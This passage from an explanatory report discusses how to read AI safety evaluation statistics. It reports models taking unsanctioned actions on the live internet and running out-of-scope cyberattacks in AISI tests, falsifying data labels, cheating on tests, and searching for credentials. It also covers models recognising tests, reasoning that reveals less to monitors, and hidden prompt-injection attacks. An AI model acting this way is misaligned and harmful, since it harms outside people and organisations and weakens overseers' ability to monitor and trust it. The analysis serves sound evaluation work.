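| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or 10,000 failures in a million uses. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass such a test 97% of the time. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure in n runs and 6.3/n with two, so a single failure in 300 runs raises it to 1.6%.

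OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, used enough runs to find a rare failure. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, with a 95% interval from about 0.10% to 0.27%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

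When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.015%, or 150 failures in a million runs. But this limit applies only to the same task with the same kind of prompt, and real users will give the model many other tasks.

### Unsanctioned actions in cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity. It had not told them to keep their actions off the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task could not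 be solved within the intended scope. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The table gives 95% intervals by Wilson's method, which suits small counts better than the usual formula.

| Runs | Share with unsanctioned action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 (8.2%) | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (20.9%) | 11.4% to 35.2% |
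| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 0.5% to 14.5% |

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of models. If AISI had run Mythos 5 half as often, the combined figure would have been lower without any model behaving differently. The other five models had no such runs, but they were run only 44 times in total, or about nine times each. With so few runs, any one of them could still have a true rate of roughly 30%.

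Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol, but this overstates the evidence because the runs were not fully independent. Later agents used material that one agent had left behind, and most of the unsanctioned actions came from one sustained line of activity. If this dependence halved the effective number of runs, the interval for all models would widen to 3.6–17.8%. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

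AISI then built a simulation based on such incidents, in which the models could not reach real systems. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The cyber classifiers were again off during these runs.

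The article doesn't give the number of runs. If it was the same for both models, the smallest number that produces both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The table compares the intervals for 48 runs with those for 500.

| Model | Rate | Interval with 48 runs | Interval with 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 18% to 43% | 25% to 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 2% to 17% | 4% to 9% |

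A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with only 48 runs each (p ≈ 0.006). But the size of the increase would be uncertain, and despite GPT-5.5's clean record, its true rate could still be about 6%, the same as Sol's.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced how often Astra went out of scope. In OpenAI's published results from the same evaluation, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%, 95% interval 9.5% to 15.2%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%, 95% interval 0.1% to 1.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12.0% differs from the 29.2%, probably because they cover different sets of scenarios. At a rate of 0.4%, a million runs like these would still include about 4,000 failures.

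### An average that improves while one test gets worse

OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that its behaviour is closer to what its developer intends. Most of the evidence supports this, but AISI's simulation does not. The table lists six failure rates for the two models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Works around an access error or warning | 64% | 19% |
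| Attacks a planted out-of-scope target during hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifies data labels in Apollo's research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Receives a serious flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completes an out-of-scope attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Plain average | 30.1% | 8.6% |

The average failure rate falls by more than two-thirds, even though the rate on the last test rises nearly fivefold and is now Astra's highest. A composite safety score based on these results would show great progress and hide the result that most resembles the July incident.

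Using the worst score instead of the average wouldn't reveal the problem either. Sol's highest failure rate is 64% and Astra's is 29.2%, so the worst score also improves. A worst-score rule treats all failures as equally harmful, but working around an access error in a low-stakes office task is much less serious than attacking someone's software.

Separate limits for each test work better here. Suppose an evaluator allows a failure rate of 25% on the warnings test and 10% in AISI's simulation. Sol exceeds only the warnings limit and Astra exceeds only the simulation limit, so the developer knows what to fix in each model. The limits can also reflect how much harm each failure would cause, in line with the rule for capability thresholds.

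Under any rule that requires a model to pass every test, a safe model may fail by chance. If a model's true level is one standard error on the safe side of each of six limits, and the errors are independent, it meets all six only 35% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running more trials on the tests with the most serious failures. They can also publish the average alongside the separate results, as long as the average doesn't decide whether the model passes.

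The second and last rows look contradictory, since both tests measure whether a model stays within its scope when a hacking task is very hard. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the company's own test as evidence of alignment, with rates of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. But that test checks whether the model attacks two planted services, while AISI's simulation gives it apparent access to the whole internet. Running either test more times wouldn't make their results agree. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that a rate of zero on its test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

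In the workplace tests, Astra's overall rate of unintended outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0% when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask for confirmation. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while the rate of data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. That rise may well be noise, but the overall figure would not show it even if it were real.

Some tests measure the worst case by repeating an attack and scoring whether any attempt succeeds. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attackers, hid malicious instructions in material that a model would read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. This measure reflects the risk from a persistent attacker better than the average success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts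 would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A model may also score better on a safety test simply because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They used principal component analysis to combine each language model's scores on standard capability tests into one capability score, which accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation in the test results. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and models' results on each safety benchmark.

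Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. A developer could therefore expect to improve scores on both by training a stronger model, with no work on safety. Other benchmarks had weak or negative correlations. Stronger models did worse on WMDP, for example, which counts knowledge useful for making weapons against a model.

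How strongly a safety property such as calibration correlated with capability could depend on the metric. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and it correlated strongly with capability. A metric that measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated only weakly.

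Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which would help readers interpret a higher score. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since truthful answers are valuable whatever produces them. The correlation doesn't prove that capability caused the improvement, because developers may have worked on capability and safety at the same time.

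One way to look for safety progress beyond what comes with capability is to compare a model's safety score with the score its capability predicts. Suppose a truthfulness score usually rises by half a point for each point on a capability index, and a new model gains 10 points on the index and 6 on truthfulness. The capability gain predicts 5 of those 6 points. If the change in truthfulness has a standard error of 2 points, the remaining point could easily be noise.

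Some recent safety measures did not improve as models became more capable. AISI measured how often models cheated in its cyber tests and found no clear trend over three generations of OpenAI's models. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, which makes Astra harder to monitor. This decline came with an improvement in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

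### How two safety grades are made

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes a grade called AILuminate. Version 1.0, from December 2024, tests how a chatbot responds to hazardous requests in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Automated evaluators flag answers that break the rules, and the grade depends mostly on how the chatbot's share of flagged answers compares with that of a reference system built from openly available models.

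| Grade | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

MLCommons sets an absolute cut-off only for its top safety grade and defines the others relative to a reference system. If that system gives bad answers 4% of the time, "good" covers rates from 2% to 6%. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference system that gives bad answers 2% of the time, a chatbot that stayed at 4% would fall from "good" to "fair".

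The overall grade can also hide a weakness concentrated in one category. The official MLCommons test has about 12,000 hidden prompts, so a chatbot that gives 11 bad answers is just under the 0.1% cut-off. If all 11 are in one category of 1,000 prompts, its failure rate there is 1.1%. MLCommons also grades each category, which reveals such cases, but 1,000 prompts without a bad answer only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% in one category at the same confidence would take about 3,000 prompts without a bad answer.

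The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades companies instead of models. For the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it gathered evidence on 33 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. A panel of experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades.

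Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, but no company scored above a D in existential safety, the domain that covers plans for advanced AI. Good marks for governance can therefore offset a poor mark for the risk that most concerns the institute. The grades also depend more on expert judgement than AILuminate's do, since another panel could weigh the same 33 indicators differently.

The AILuminate and Safety Index grades measure different things. A company could publish excellent safety plans and still release a chatbot that often gives dangerous advice. Averaging the two grades would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning.

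### Thirty measures at once

In an automated behavioural audit, one AI model puts the tested model through many invented situations, and another scores the transcripts on measures such as deception, flattery and willingness to help with misuse. If an audit has 30 independent measures and nothing has changed since the last model, the chance that at least one measure shows a statistically significant change at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. On average, 1.5 measures will show one.

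AISI's cheating test shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It covered five models, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each. Alongside the three OpenAI models, AISI tested Claude Opus 4.7, which cheated in 9.1% of runs, and Claude Mythos Preview, which cheated in 7.8%. If we treat all runs as independent, three of the ten pairwise differences between models are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If we divide that 5% among the ten comparisons, only the largest difference, between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, is still significant. There is good evidence that those two models differ, but the full ranking of the five is unreliable.

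The same correction for 30 measures raises the required change from 1.96 to about 3.1 standard errors. This keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%, but it cuts the chance of detecting a real change of 3 standard errors from 85% to 44%, which is a serious drawback in a safety audit.

A better approach is to use the first audit as a screen, then repeat the measures that moved, with new situations. About 1.5 of 30 unchanged measures would appear to move by chance in the first round, and only 5% of those would appear to move again in the second, so the chance that any false alarm survives is about 7%. A real change of 3 standard errors would show up in both rounds 72% of the time. The repeat takes fairly little work because it covers only a few measures.

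System cards use simpler methods. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and notes that a worse result for hateful content in its image tests is not statistically significant. These checks apply to one measure at a time, but agreement between measures is also useful evidence, even when no single difference is conclusive. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra did better than Sol in all six categories of its tests for users under 18. If the differences were independent noise, all six would favour Astra only 1.6% of the time.

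The Mythos Preview system card calls the model Anthropic's best-aligned so far "by essentially all available measures", but adds that its rare misaligned actions can be very concerning because it is so capable. Agreement across measures can show that typical behaviour has improved, but it provides little evidence about rare actions. Audit measures are also correlated when they come from the same transcripts, so improvement on 30 of them is weaker evidence than improvement on 30 independent tests would be.

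### When the model recognises the test

AISI uses the term evaluation awareness for models "recognising when they are being evaluated, and altering their behaviour as a result". Developers often measure only the first part, by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning. The level a safety test measures then depends on how realistic the test seems to the model, which can vary between models.

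Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, the model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

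The 2026 figures for Astra are higher, although the tests differ. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

A new AI model can appear safer than its predecessor only because it recognises more tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 10% of tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour is 9%. If its successor recognises 50%, the observed rate falls to 5%, even though its behaviour outside tests is the same.

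OpenAI's replayed coding tasks allow a rough check on this explanation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next turn, with an AI system simulating the tools. Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra received 34, a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the fall is 30% to 69%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Sol's reasoning showed signs of awareness of being tested in 2.8% of tasks, and Astra's did in 9.6%. Under the simple model, that difference would reduce the flags by only 7%. For awareness to explain the whole fall, Astra would have had to recognise about 55% of the tasks as tests.

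When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned a test, the fall in misbehaviour was 57%. The improvement on these tasks therefore seems mostly real, unless Astra often recognises a test without mentioning it. Weaker monitoring could also account for some of the fall, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, its rate for Astra would have to be as low as 42% to account for the whole fall.

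The count also hides an increase in flags for searching for passwords and other credentials. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, rejects any general claim about alignment based on flag counts from everyday tasks. The criticism is fair for rare, extreme behaviour, which may appear only under unusual pressure. But the counts are good evidence about ordinary coding work at OpenAI, though OpenAI says they are less informative about use outside the company.

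Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that no real system was involved, the 29.2% figure would overstate the risk in real use. But other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope, so such a belief offers little protection. AISI has begun further experiments to find out how much the belief affects Astra's actions.

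Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses any awareness it doesn't express. Anthropic therefore also looked for awareness in Mythos Preview's internal activity and studied what happened when it suppressed the representations involved. AISI has built a tool that imitates real use more closely. More realistic tests should give better estimates, but as with any change of test, new results can't be compared with earlier ones until evaluators have run older models on the new version.
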